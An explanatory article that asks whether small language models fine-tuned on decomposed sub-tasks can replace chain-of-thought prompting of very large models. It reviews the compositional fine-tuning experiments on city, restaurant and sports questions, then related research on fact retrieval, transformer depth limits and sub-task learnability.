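# Can fine-tuning on decomposed sub-tasks replace chain-of-thought prompting of very large language models, and at what data and cost?

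## What are the two approaches, and why did step-by-step reasoning seem to need a very large model?

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Many of the tasks people give it take several steps, such as solving a word problem that requires two sums, or making a recommendation that fits somebody's tastes. One common approach is to show a very large general-purpose model how to work through the steps in the text of the request. Another is to train a much smaller model beforehand on the parts of the task. The large model needs almost no data from its user but costs a lot to run, while the small one is cheap to run but needs training data that somebody has to produce.

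*Learning to Perform Complex Tasks through Compositional Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Bursztyn, Demeter and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches, mostly on travel and restaurant recommendations. A typical item reads: "You don't like cold weather. Between London and Lisbon, you should visit ...". The right continuation is "Lisbon". To answer reliably, a model has to take several steps that the question doesn't state: infer a preference for warmth from the dislike of cold, recall some information about the climate of both cities, and compare them.

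### Prompting and fine-tuning

A model's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers inside it that determine its output. Training sets these numbers, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. DaVinci, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and the large model in the travel experiment, has 175 billion. A model takes in and produces text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the model runs once through all its layers, which is called a *forward pass*. The price of a query therefore depends roughly on the model's size and the number of tokens it takes in and produces.

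The *prompt* is the text that a user sends. Prompting leaves the weights as they were. In *few-shot prompting* the prompt contains a handful of solved examples ahead of the real question, and "8-shot" means eight of them. In an ordinary 8-shot prompt for the travel task, each example would end with the name of a city and nothing more. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer, and *chain-of-thought prompting* gets a model to write one by putting such steps into the examples, or simply by asking for them. Bursztyn and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand for each domain, every one with the relevant facts, the comparison that follows from them and the resulting choice. Such a prompt looks roughly like this (the wording and the rounded temperatures are illustrative):

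> You don't like cold weather. Between Oslo and Cairo, you should visit ... The average temperature in Oslo is 6C. The average temperature in Cairo is 22C. Cairo is the warmer city. You don't like cold weather, so you should visit Cairo.
>
> *[seven more worked examples, with other cities and other preferences]*
>
> You don't like cold weather. Between London and Lisbon, you should visit ...

A large enough model continues the pattern by writing a temperature for London and one for Lisbon, stating which city is warmer, and ending with "Lisbon". *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed that the examples weren't necessary. Just adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer got large models to write steps and score much better on arithmetic and logic.

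*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on examples of a chosen task. It changes the weights, so that afterwards the prompt can be the bare question. The plainest version, *end-to-end training*, uses only inputs and final answers of the whole task. The alternative is to add data for the *sub-tasks*, meaning parts of the task that have their own inputs and correct outputs. For the running example the data would look like this:

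| What the row teaches | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The average temperature in Lisbon is | 17.5C |
| Reading a preference | You don't like cold weather | You like warmer weather |
| A comparison | Between London and Lisbon, the city with warmer weather is | Lisbon |
| The whole task | You don't like cold weather. Between London and Lisbon, you should visit | Lisbon |

End-to-end training would keep only the last row. A real training set has thousands of rows, and if the test uses London and Lisbon, the comparisons and decisions in the training data must use other cities. Otherwise the model could pass by recalling the answer.

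People can write the correct outputs, take them from a database (the city temperatures came from Wikipedia), or have a larger model produce them. Training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" is called *distillation*. *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues.

### Where the size threshold came from

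The belief that step-by-step reasoning needs a very large model comes largely from a Google Research paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote eight maths word problems with worked solutions and put them before each test question. For comparison, they used "standard prompting", where the examples gave only the answers. They did no fine-tuning. The models came from five families (GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI; LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google) and ranged from about 350 million to 540 billion parameters. The tests covered arithmetic, commonsense questions and small symbolic puzzles.

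On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 improved from 15.6% correct with standard prompting to 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. A GPT-3 model of about 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion parameters and hurts most models below 10 billion.

PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 56.9% on GSM8K using a prompt with eight examples, which one person could write in an afternoon. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the task and paired with a second model to check its answers. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tentatively drew the lesson that, for general reasoning problems, using large models may be more effective than training small ones for specific tasks.

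Small models failed because their chains of thought were fluent but illogical. Some chains never reached an answer that a program could extract, and the models were also weak at plain arithmetic. They failed even on puzzles where the prompt showed the exact procedure and they only had to repeat it with new words, such as joining the last letters of two names. Medium-sized models made subtler mistakes. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question and 18 to a missing step. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, that model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter version converted the feet to inches first and got 8.

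The team also tested whether the gain came from the content of the steps or only from the longer answer, which gives a model more forward passes. They prompted models to write a row of dots in place of the steps and, in another run, to write the steps after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as standard prompting, so in these models, at least, the gain depended on writing meaningful steps before the answer.

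The threshold is approximate. With chains of thought, PaLM at 62 billion parameters rose from 9.6% to 29.9% on GSM8K, and since the next size down was 8 billion, the turning point for that family could lie anywhere in between. The threshold also depends on the task. When the task was to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, chains of thought raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 55.1% to 75.2%. Size does not explain everything either, since LaMDA at 137 billion parameters gained about 8 points on GSM8K, while GPT-3 at 175 billion gained 31. Wei and colleagues note that size tends to go together with other factors, such as the amount of computation spent on training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) also gives the threshold in terms of training computation, as about 10²³ arithmetic operations. The 2022 data support a claim about how the models of that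 time performed on hard multi-step problems. They do not show that a small model cannot learn to reason, because nobody in that experiment tried to teach one.

### Three forms of training on the parts

Wei and colleagues listed the cost of running such large models as a limitation and suggested looking for ways to induce reasoning in smaller ones. Several groups did so within the year. Their methods differ mainly in how they process an incoming question.

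Bursztyn and colleagues trained one model to answer directly. In their method, *compositional fine-tuning* (CFT), the model learns the simpler sub-tasks first and then the ones that depend on them. For the travel task, the first phase covers facts and how to interpret preferences, and the second covers comparisons and whole decisions. Asked about London and Lisbon, the finished model outputs only the city name. Any comparison happens inside the forward pass, where users can't see it. The outputs are therefore very short, and on the researchers' own tests the model came close to or beat a prompted model many times larger. (The exact ratio is a little uncertain because they put their small model, GPT-3's Curie, at 13 billion parameters, while Wei and colleagues presumed 6.7 billion for the version they tested.) CFT requires a decomposition that is known in advance and is much the same for every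 question. Bursztyn and colleagues say it does not suit collections of questions that each need a different kind of step.

A small model can also learn to write the steps out. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) uses distillation, in which students as small as 0.3 billion parameters train on reasoned solutions written by teachers of more than 100 billion. For the running example, the target output would be the two temperatures, the comparison and then "Lisbon", all as one answer. Because each solution already contains the decomposition, the person preparing the data need not work out the sub-tasks by hand or make them separate training items. However, this method uses more tokens per query, and the students' reasoning was sometimes repetitive or irrelevant.

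The remaining option is to give separate steps to separate models. *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models* (Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan, 2022) trained a pair of small models, again on the outputs of a larger one. The *decomposer* splits a question into sub-questions and the *solver* answers them. With London and Lisbon, the decomposer might produce "What is the average temperature in London?", the same question for Lisbon, and "Which is warmer?", and the solver would answer them in order. An engineer can then inspect, replace or enlarge either model separately. But even a good solver will fail if the sub-questions are poor, and every question involves two models.

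### How the comparison has shifted since 2022

All of this work assumed that the alternative was a large model that would reason step by step only if the prompt showed or told it to. Such models have mostly been replaced by *reasoning models*, which are trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without examples in the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

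*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a first version, R1-Zero, was trained only with simple rule-based rewards for a correct final answer (or code that ran properly) and for keeping to the required format, without any written-out reasoning to imitate. Its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the company started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning.

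By late 2026 the leading models reason by default, and in several of them reasoning cannot be turned off. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to set reasoning to "none". Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same restriction, according to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation. Both companies charge for the reasoning as output, though users never see the raw text. OpenAI says the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

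Strong recent models have little need for a carefully written 8-shot prompt. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples no longer improved these models' mathematical reasoning and served mainly to set the format of the answer. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that examples from the dataset made reasoning models significantly worse, while simply asking them to think step by step added little. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide from the time of its o3 model, told developers to avoid chain-of-thought prompts and to try without examples first. The appropriate baseline for a small model trained on sub-tasks is therefore now usually a large reasoning model that gets the question about London and Lisbon without examples, perhaps with a line of instruction.

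The 100-billion figure is also out of date. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), chains of thought start to help at smaller and smaller sizes as developers fine-tune models for them. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models of at most 35 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the one-third of models that benefited most gained about 69 points from reasoning step by step.

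It is harder to tell whether larger models still benefit *more* than small ones, because models now often reason even when asked for the answer alone, so the "direct" score already includes part of the benefit. Ariel and colleagues compared series of models that one developer had released in several sizes. On competition maths, larger models gained more from reasoning in seven of eight series when the researchers only asked for a bare answer, but in four of eight when they forced one by starting the answer themselves and cutting the model off a few words later. On a set of logic and language tasks, forcing a bare answer instead raised the count from six series to all eight. This problem probably affects the 2022 result less, because its baseline used examples with bare answers. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples into a GSM8K prompt, the share of answers that ran long dropped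 from 44% to 4%.

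## Did a small model trained on sub-tasks match a large one that was prompted?

The small model nearly matched the large one on questions about cities. After Bursztyn and colleagues applied compositional fine-tuning to GPT-3's Curie, it chose the right city 95% of the time, against 98% for DaVinci with an 8-shot chain-of-thought prompt. On questions about restaurants, Curie scored 74% and DaVinci 55%, but this comparison was uneven because Curie's training had included the relevant facts and DaVinci had no access to them.

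### Decompose, Demonstrate, Fine-Tune

The method has three steps. In the first, Decompose, Bursztyn and colleagues split the task by hand, as in the London and Lisbon example. They call a whole question, with one preference and two options, a *decision template*. It depends on a *factual comparison* of the two cities, which depends on two *factual statements*, one for each city's temperature.

The Demonstrate step filled set phrases with city names to produce examples of each sub-task. A factual statement has one wording. A comparison has two, one that names the attribute ("the city with higher average temperature is") and one that implies it ("the city with warmer weather is"). A decision has eight, because the preference can be positive or negative, concern "you" or "someone", and be phrased directly or indirectly ("If I were you, I would visit"). With two attributes per domain and two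 directions for each (higher or lower), a single pair of cities gives 4 factual statements, 8 comparisons and 32 decisions.

The Fine-Tune step trains the model on the factual statements first, then on the comparisons and decisions shuffled together. The idea comes from *curriculum learning*, in which a model is trained on easy material before hard material. Earlier work on language had mostly ranked examples by difficulty, for instance by putting short sentences before long ones, whereas CFT ranks the tasks. Bursztyn and colleagues report no run that mixed everything in a single phase, so their results show what the sub-tasks contributed but not whether the order mattered.

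### The test questions

The travel data covered 347 well-known cities, each with an average temperature and a population. For the dining data, the team drew 240 Toronto restaurants at random from a dataset published by the review site Yelp. Each restaurant had a price level, also from Yelp, and a distance from an imaginary location. The researchers used random numbers for the distances so that no model could know them beforehand.

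Curie's training data included factual statements about every item, 694 for cities and 480 for restaurants. It included comparisons and decisions for only 30% of the items, and the test questions used the other 70%. If Lisbon was a test city, the training data gave its temperature but included no comparisons involving Lisbon. To answer correctly, Curie had to apply what it had learned from comparing other cities to Lisbon's temperature, which had appeared only in a factual statement.

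The questions only compared cities that differed by at least 10°C or 2.5 million people, and restaurants that differed by at least one price level or three miles. The training items gave about 1,970 pairs of cities and 2,320 pairs of restaurants, which produced roughly 15,800 and 18,500 comparisons, respectively. There were about four times as many possible decisions as comparisons, so the researchers sampled decisions until both sub-tasks had the same number of tokens. They also swapped the order of the two names half the time so that a model couldn't learn to pick by position.

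A model scored a point when it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. With two candidates, guessing gives 50%. Curie without fine-tuning scored far lower, 6% on cities and 18% on restaurants. The scoring covered only the model's five most likely outputs, so presumably the right name was usually not among them. A model could therefore climb from 6% to about 50% just by learning to answer with one of the two names.

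### The main results

| Model and method | Cities | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci, 8-shot prompt with answers only | 83% ± 8 | 54% ± 9 |
| DaVinci, 8-shot chain-of-thought prompt | 98% ± 2 | 55% ± 7 |
| Curie, 8-shot chain-of-thought prompt | 50% ± 12 | 50% ± 6 |
| Curie, compositional fine-tuning | 95% ± 1 | 74% ± 5 |

The ± figures are presumably the spread across the different wordings. To save money, the team ran DaVinci on 3,200 questions per domain, compared with 6,400 for the fine-tuned Curie. Bursztyn and colleagues describe the restaurant result as 35% better than chain-of-thought prompting, which is a relative improvement; the gap is 19 percentage points.

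Chain-of-thought prompting did nothing for the small model, in line with what Wei and colleagues had found on other tasks. But the gap between 50% and 95% on cities is not all due to the sub-tasks. The team also trained Curie on every combination of the three kinds of data and tested each version on decisions:

| Curie's training data | Cities | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 18% |
| Facts | 27% | 13% |
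| Comparisons | 54% | 51% |
| Decisions (end-to-end training) | 89% | 52% |
| Facts and comparisons | 63% | 54% |
| Facts and decisions | 92% | 55% |
| Comparisons and decisions | 88% | 53% |
| All three | 95% | 74% |

For cities, end-to-end training alone reached 89%, which was higher than DaVinci with an ordinary 8-shot prompt. Adding both facts and comparisons to the training raised accuracy by six points. Most of Curie's success here therefore came from end-to-end training, helped by information it had already learned about the world's cities.

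The restaurant results look quite different. Curie scored clearly above chance only when trained on all three kinds of data, and no partial combination got past 55%. With all three, it scored 75% on comparisons and 74% on decisions. Since these scores are almost the same, Curie seems to have had little trouble interpreting preferences. Its errors came from recalling or comparing the facts.

The full mix contained almost twice as much text as facts and decisions alone, so the gain could have come from the extra data. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this by adding more decisions to the smaller mix until the totals matched, at about 367,000 tokens for cities and 581,000 for restaurants. The smaller mix's score rose only from 92% to 93% for cities, where the full mix scored 95%, and from 55% to 56% for restaurants, where the full mix scored 74%. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that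 sub-tasks teach something that more examples of the whole task do not. Most of that evidence comes from the restaurants, because the two-point difference for cities could easily be luck, and the researchers report no repeat training runs.

Another experiment tested whether Curie could carry a skill from one attribute to another. It saw facts and comparisons for both attributes but decisions for only one, and then had to make decisions about both. Accuracy dropped, and most errors came from negative wordings for the attribute without decisions, such as "You don't like cold weather" for a model that had only practised decisions about population. The team then added 12 short statements per domain to the first phase, of the kind "You don't like cold weather" → "You like warmer weather". The results improved in all four cases:

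| Decisions in training | Without the 12 statements | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, population only | 84% | 89% |
| Cities, weather only | 88% | 90% |
| Restaurants, distance only | 56% | 65% |
| Restaurants, price only | 67% | 69% |

Only the nine-point gain for distance is larger than the spread across wordings. Still, a dozen statements is very little data compared with the many thousands of comparisons, and the team knew what to write because they could see from the decomposition where the model was failing. An engineer who trains only on whole questions and answers would find such failures harder to spot.

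### Who had the restaurant facts?

DaVinci could not have done well on the restaurant questions. The distances were random numbers that appeared only in Curie's training data. DaVinci's prompt contained eight worked examples about other restaurants, so its chain of thought for a new question had to start with a made-up distance, and its expected score on distance questions was 50%. It could make an informed guess about prices, because a restaurant's name suggests how expensive it is, and the prompted models scored up to 65% on price questions.

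Bursztyn and colleagues see in this "a fundamental limitation of chain of thought prompting" where facts are hard to access. That holds for a prompt that leaves the facts out, but a prompt can include them. Each question depends on just two of the 480 restaurant facts. Those two take up fewer than 30 tokens, and a simple program could have looked them up by the restaurants' names. The chain-of-thought prompt was about 625 tokens long, so adding them would have kept it well within the roughly 2,000 tokens GPT-3 could take in at a time in 2022. The full table would not have fitted, since the paper's token counts imply that it comes to about 6,600 tokens.

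Nobody ran that test. On the city questions, where DaVinci could recall the facts, it got 98% right. Comparing two distances is no harder than comparing two temperatures, so DaVinci would probably have scored in the nineties on restaurants too, about twenty points above Curie's 74%. Curie might also have scored much higher if its prompt had included the facts. Its training data included every fact, but its score is what a model would get by recalling the answers to about half of the questions and guessing the rest.

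Even the close result on cities is partly due to Curie's training on the temperature and population of all 347 cities, while DaVinci relied on memory. Without those statements in its training data, Curie reached 88% or 89%, trailing DaVinci by nine or ten points rather than three. The experiment did not include the comparison that would best answer the question, with the same facts in both models' prompts.

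### Facts in the weights or facts in the prompt

Later research has examined this choice directly, and most of it favours the prompt for facts that are new to the model. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States that took place after their models' training had ended. They then either continued training the models on the relevant Wikipedia passages or used *retrieval*, in which a program searches a collection of texts for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt. The scores for Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, were:

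| Mistral 7B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No help | 48.1% |
| Trained on the passages | 50.4% |
| Trained on the passages and ten paraphrases of each | 58.8% |
| Retrieval, no training | 87.5% |
| Retrieval, after training with paraphrases | 83.0% |

Training on the passages hardly helped, and the trained model did slightly worse with retrieval than the untrained one. The test somewhat favours retrieval, since the questions came from the same passages that the program searched. Ovadia and colleagues also trained only on plain text, without the practice questions that CFT provides.

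*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) is a closer parallel to the restaurants. It used OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services to teach five models 150 facts about 25 invented people, such as their weight, height and age. After 30 passes through the data, the OpenAI models could repeat the answers almost perfectly. The Google models failed to memorise the facts. On questions about whether a person weighed more than 150 pounds, the most improved model's accuracy rose from 38% to 45%. No model improved on questions that compared two people, such as which of them was heavier.

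These models were much stronger than Curie but failed at nearly the same task that Curie partly learned, probably because Wu and colleagues gave them no comparisons to practise on. The restaurant experiment deserves more credit than the results against DaVinci suggest, because it showed that a small model can learn to compare facts it has only read as statements if it also trains on comparisons between other items.

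Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, offer part of an explanation. They trained a model of 410 million parameters on the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed that sentence almost perfectly, but when the prompt was a list entry ("- Capital of X:") it got 0% right, even after four times as much training on the statements. A second model was first trained on other countries, whose capitals it saw in five different forms, none of them the list entry. It was then trained on the same statements as the first model, and answered 97.7% of the list entries correctly. When the initial training covered currencies instead of capitals, the score was 90%.

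So a model can store a fact but fail to retrieve it when a question is worded differently, and it can learn to retrieve it from training on unrelated facts. This fits the restaurant results, where practice on 72 restaurants helped Curie use facts it had learned about the other 168. It does not fully explain them, because decisions are also a form of practice, yet training on facts plus decisions reached only 55%. One possible reason is that half of the comparisons name the stored attribute. Jang and colleagues also tested only recall, which is simpler than comparing two recalled values.

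Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested whether it could use them in reverse. In one test, the model was told that a named fictional celebrity had directed a certain film, then had to pick the name from a list when given only the description. It was almost always right with the facts in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The model also did better with the facts in the prompt when tested on a hundred made-up comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but the gap was smaller.

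The researchers then had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions that followed from the training facts, and they added these to the fine-tuning data. This closed most of the gap, and in many tests the fine-tuned model outperformed the one with the facts in its prompt. CFT's comparisons resemble these additions, since each is a conclusion drawn from two stored facts. Bursztyn and colleagues left out the conclusions about test items to measure generalisation. A business that only wanted correct recommendations could include them all, and the restaurant score would probably rise well above 74%.

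Some recent work is more favourable to storing facts in a model's weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that writing facts into selected weights let a 1.7-billion-parameter model answer 82% of questions about them, and a 4-billion-parameter model 90%. The prompt was 75 tokens long, against 90 to 827 tokens with retrieval. Retrieval worked well when it searched single sentences, but it missed facts in longer chunks of text and when a question needed several facts. Using both methods together gave 98% to 99%. However, adding poor retrieval to the smaller model made its results worse, because a wrong passage in the prompt could lead it to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

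*Where Should a Document Live* (2026) points out that a model must process the facts in a prompt again for every query and can take in only a limited amount of text. Neither drawback matters much for two short facts about two restaurants. Facts in a prompt are also easier to update. When a restaurant raises its prices, somebody can edit one row in a database, whereas a fine-tuned model needs another round of training. On the whole, the restaurant experiment put the facts in the less reliable place, and its 19-point margin is not evidence that a small model reasons better than a large one.

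### The sports test

The last comparison used a task from Wei and colleagues, in which a model judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. In one example, João Moutinho catches a screen pass in the NFC championship. Moutinho plays soccer and the NFC championship is an American football game, so the sentence is implausible. The sub-tasks are to name the athlete's sport, name the sport the action belongs to, and check whether they match.

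Bursztyn and colleagues took their data from chains of thought that a large model had already written for this task. They kept the 815 of 980 items that the large model had answered correctly, and extracted 390 statements about athletes and 182 about actions. They trained Curie on all of these statements and half of the questions, tested it on the other half, then repeated this with the halves swapped. Curie answered 95.8% correctly in one round and 95.6% in the other, so they concluded that it performed about as well as the large model with chain-of-thought prompting.

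The filtering undermines this conclusion. The 815 remaining items were the ones the large model got right, so its score on them is 100% by construction, and the small model, Curie, did slightly worse on the only questions both answered. Comparing Curie's score with the large model's 83% on the full set would be unfair too, because Curie wasn't tested on the 165 items the large model got wrong, which were probably harder than average. Curie's score on all 980 items would be about 80% if it got none of those right and about 96% if it got them all right, so the experiment doesn't show whether Curie was a little worse than the large model or much better.

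Curie also had an advantage over the large model because its training included the sports of the athletes and actions in the test questions. It mostly had to check whether two stored labels matched. The large model had produced those labels, so this is a case of distillation, and an athlete outside the list would need a new training statement. Some labels may be wrong, because the filter checked only the answers, and Wei and colleagues warn that a model can easily reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question through faulty reasoning.

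Training still clearly made Curie useful for a task it could barely do with prompting. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a version of Curie with a chain-of-thought prompt scored only 4.4% on the unfiltered task. It is unknown how much of the gain came from the sub-tasks, because Bursztyn and colleagues report no version trained on the questions alone.

### Was the small model 7.4% of the size?

The paper's headline figure is that CFT needs a model "only 7.4% of the size", which is 13 billion parameters divided by 175 billion. OpenAI had not published Curie's size when people began to estimate it, and the 13 billion is probably wrong. The research group EleutherAI ran OpenAI's models through several standard tests and compared the scores with those in the original GPT-3 paper, where the sizes are known. In EleutherAI's *gpt3 model sizes*, Curie lines up with the version of 6.7 billion parameters:

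| Model | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 64.5% | 67.4% | 78.0% |
| Curie | 65.6% | 68.5% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 67.9% | 70.9% | 78.5% |

Winogrande, HellaSwag and PIQA are multiple-choice tests of commonsense knowledge. OpenAI later listed the same figure in its model index for researchers. A developer quoted it in a thread on the company's forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, and asked why it differed from the 13 billion in a 2021 research paper. Another user replied that the larger number was a mistake.

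Curie had 6.7 billion parameters, about 3.8% of DaVinci's size. The correction helps the authors' case, since their small model was only about half as large as they thought. It doesn't change their price comparison, because they based their estimate of a roughly 50-fold advantage on OpenAI's actual prices, not the parameter count.

### Limits and later work

Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only GPT-3 and only in English. They also decomposed the tasks by hand, and they do not know whether this can be fully automated or whether a different decomposition of the same task would work equally well. CFT also needs every question to involve similar steps, so it suits a travel service that always compares two cities on one attribute, but not a help desk where one customer needs a refund calculated and the next needs a contract interpreted.

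Even within recommendations, the test covered only questions with one preference and two options. A real traveller may want somewhere warm, cheap and quiet, and have fifty cities to choose from. The researchers suggest that another program could break such a request into pairwise decisions and combine the answers, but they did not try it. If finding the best of fifty cities took 49 comparisons, each independently 95% accurate, all of them would be correct only about 8% of the time, although some errors would not change the final choice.

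The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly, because OpenAI shut down Curie and DaVinci, along with customers' fine-tuned versions, on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. The data and code are public, so somebody could run the same test on open models and add the missing condition, in which the prompt includes the facts. No such replication appears to have been published.

Related ideas have appeared since, some under confusingly similar names. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on short texts that each combined up to three language skills. Afterwards the model was better at combining four or five skills, even kinds of skill left out of the training. This goes further than CFT, which was tested on new cities and restaurants but always with the same combination of sub-tasks.

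In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), 7-billion-parameter models learned to write out the reasoning for single tasks in a format that let one chain follow another. For a combined task, the models wrote the first chain and then the second. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) is closer to the original idea, but it put the easier problems in the prompt, ahead of the combined one. The researchers could read the intermediate values from the models' internal activity. When the easier problems did not match the combined one, the models failed, which suggests that they were building the answer from the parts.

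## Must the steps be written out, or can training build them in?

Curie got its result on cities without writing any steps, which suggests that the training used by Bursztyn and colleagues can replace written steps for at least one kind of question. For other kinds, training can fail in two ways. A network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take in a row without writing anything down. Even with enough layers, training may not find weights that use them properly.

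### How many steps fit into one forward pass

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that process the tokens of a text in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A step that needs the result of another step must therefore happen in a higher layer, and a long enough chain of such steps needs more layers than the model has. A longer input gives each layer more to process but adds no layers. Writing out intermediate results helps because the model reads each one back as part of its input and can start the next step at the bottom layer.

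Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from this. The gain depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more; Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where it helps |
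| About n | Also any task that means keeping track of one of a fixed set of states, symbol by symbol |
| Some power of n, such as n² or n³ | Everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n |

For example, a transformer can't reliably tell whether a large enough network of one-way streets contains a route between two places if it answers at once, but it can if it first writes about n² tokens, where n is the length of the input.

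The limits in the table rest on standard conjectures in complexity theory and apply as inputs grow arbitrarily long, so a given model may still solve short problems. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist for a slightly modified transformer, and training might not find them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested similar predictions in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. In one task, the input lists a series of rearrangements of five items, and the model has to work out the final order. The researchers trained one group of models to give only the final answer. A second group learned to write the order after each rearrangement and could use what it had written as input for later steps. A third group learned to predict the same intermediate orders, but its predictions were not fed back as input.

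This third group is the closest to compositional fine-tuning, because the models practise the intermediate results but don't write them down when tested. Only the models that wrote out the steps solved the shell game well. The others, including this group, mostly stayed around 20%, the level of guessing. But practice on the intermediate results always beat training on answers alone. Even shallow models from the third group did well on inputs of moderate length when the task was to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, which a network can do largely in parallel.

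He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many steps a model can do in a single pass. They trained small transformers to combine a series of rotations drawn from a set of 60, again with the correct running result as a training signal at every position. Without writing out any steps, a model with 2 layers kept track of about 8 rotations, one with 4 layers about 30, and one with 8 layers about 110. Models that wrote the running result after every rotation solved all the lengths tested, up to 128. Models that skipped some of the running results stayed at chance. They should have more than enough layers to combine two rotations in one pass, so training probably failed to find a solution that existed.

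The question about London and Lisbon takes about three sequential steps: recalling both temperatures at once, comparing them, and matching the result to the preference. The model is deep enough for that, but it might not be for a long itinerary in which every booking depends on the one before.

He and colleagues also tested four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They let each model finish its chain of thought, replaced the chain with filler, and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder competition, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 82 points. The largest model kept the most accuracy on MATH-500, about 33%, against 13% for the weakest, but the drop hardly varied with model size. But all four models had learned to rely on a chain, so the test doesn't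 show how well they could do if trained to answer directly.

### Why practice on the steps helps a model learn

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that examples of the intermediate steps can make a practically unlearnable task learnable. In their main example, *bit-subset parity*, the learner must work out whether a particular half of the positions in a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or an even number of ones. It sees many strings with their correct answers, but isn't told which positions count.

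Take the 8-bit string 10110100, and suppose that positions 1, 3, 5 and 6 count. They contain 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is "odd". Split into steps, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions 1 and 3 (1 and 1) | Even |
| 2 | Positions 5 and 6 (0 and 1) | Odd |
| 3 | The results of steps 1 and 2 | Odd |

A learner that sees only final answers has to find the right set of four positions among 70 possible sets in an 8-bit string. A 32-bit string has about 600 million possible sets. The learner also can't tell when it is getting close, because a set with even one wrong position gives the correct answer exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. If the training data includes the result of each step, the learner can solve one small problem at a time. Step 1 depends on only two bits, so the learner has to choose among only 28 pairs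 of positions in an 8-bit string, or 496 in a 32-bit string.

Wies and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let d be the length of the string and ε the error rate the user will accept. When the training data includes the steps, on the order of (d/ε)² training updates are enough, so doubling the length of the string about quadruples that number. Without the steps, the error rate stays near 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially with d. In an experiment, an ordinary transformer trained only on final answers showed no learning on the 32-bit version after more than 2 million updates, but it learned the task easily when the data included the steps.

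The exponential gap holds only for training that uses the full data in every update. Other researchers have shown that the more common method, which uses small random batches, can learn parities from a specially prepared starting point. Wies and colleagues also proved more broadly that, with enough intermediate results to learn from, a network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are unlearnable without the intermediate results. The guarantee requires many steps, though, and Wies and colleagues left open whether a handful of sub-tasks could give a similar advantage.

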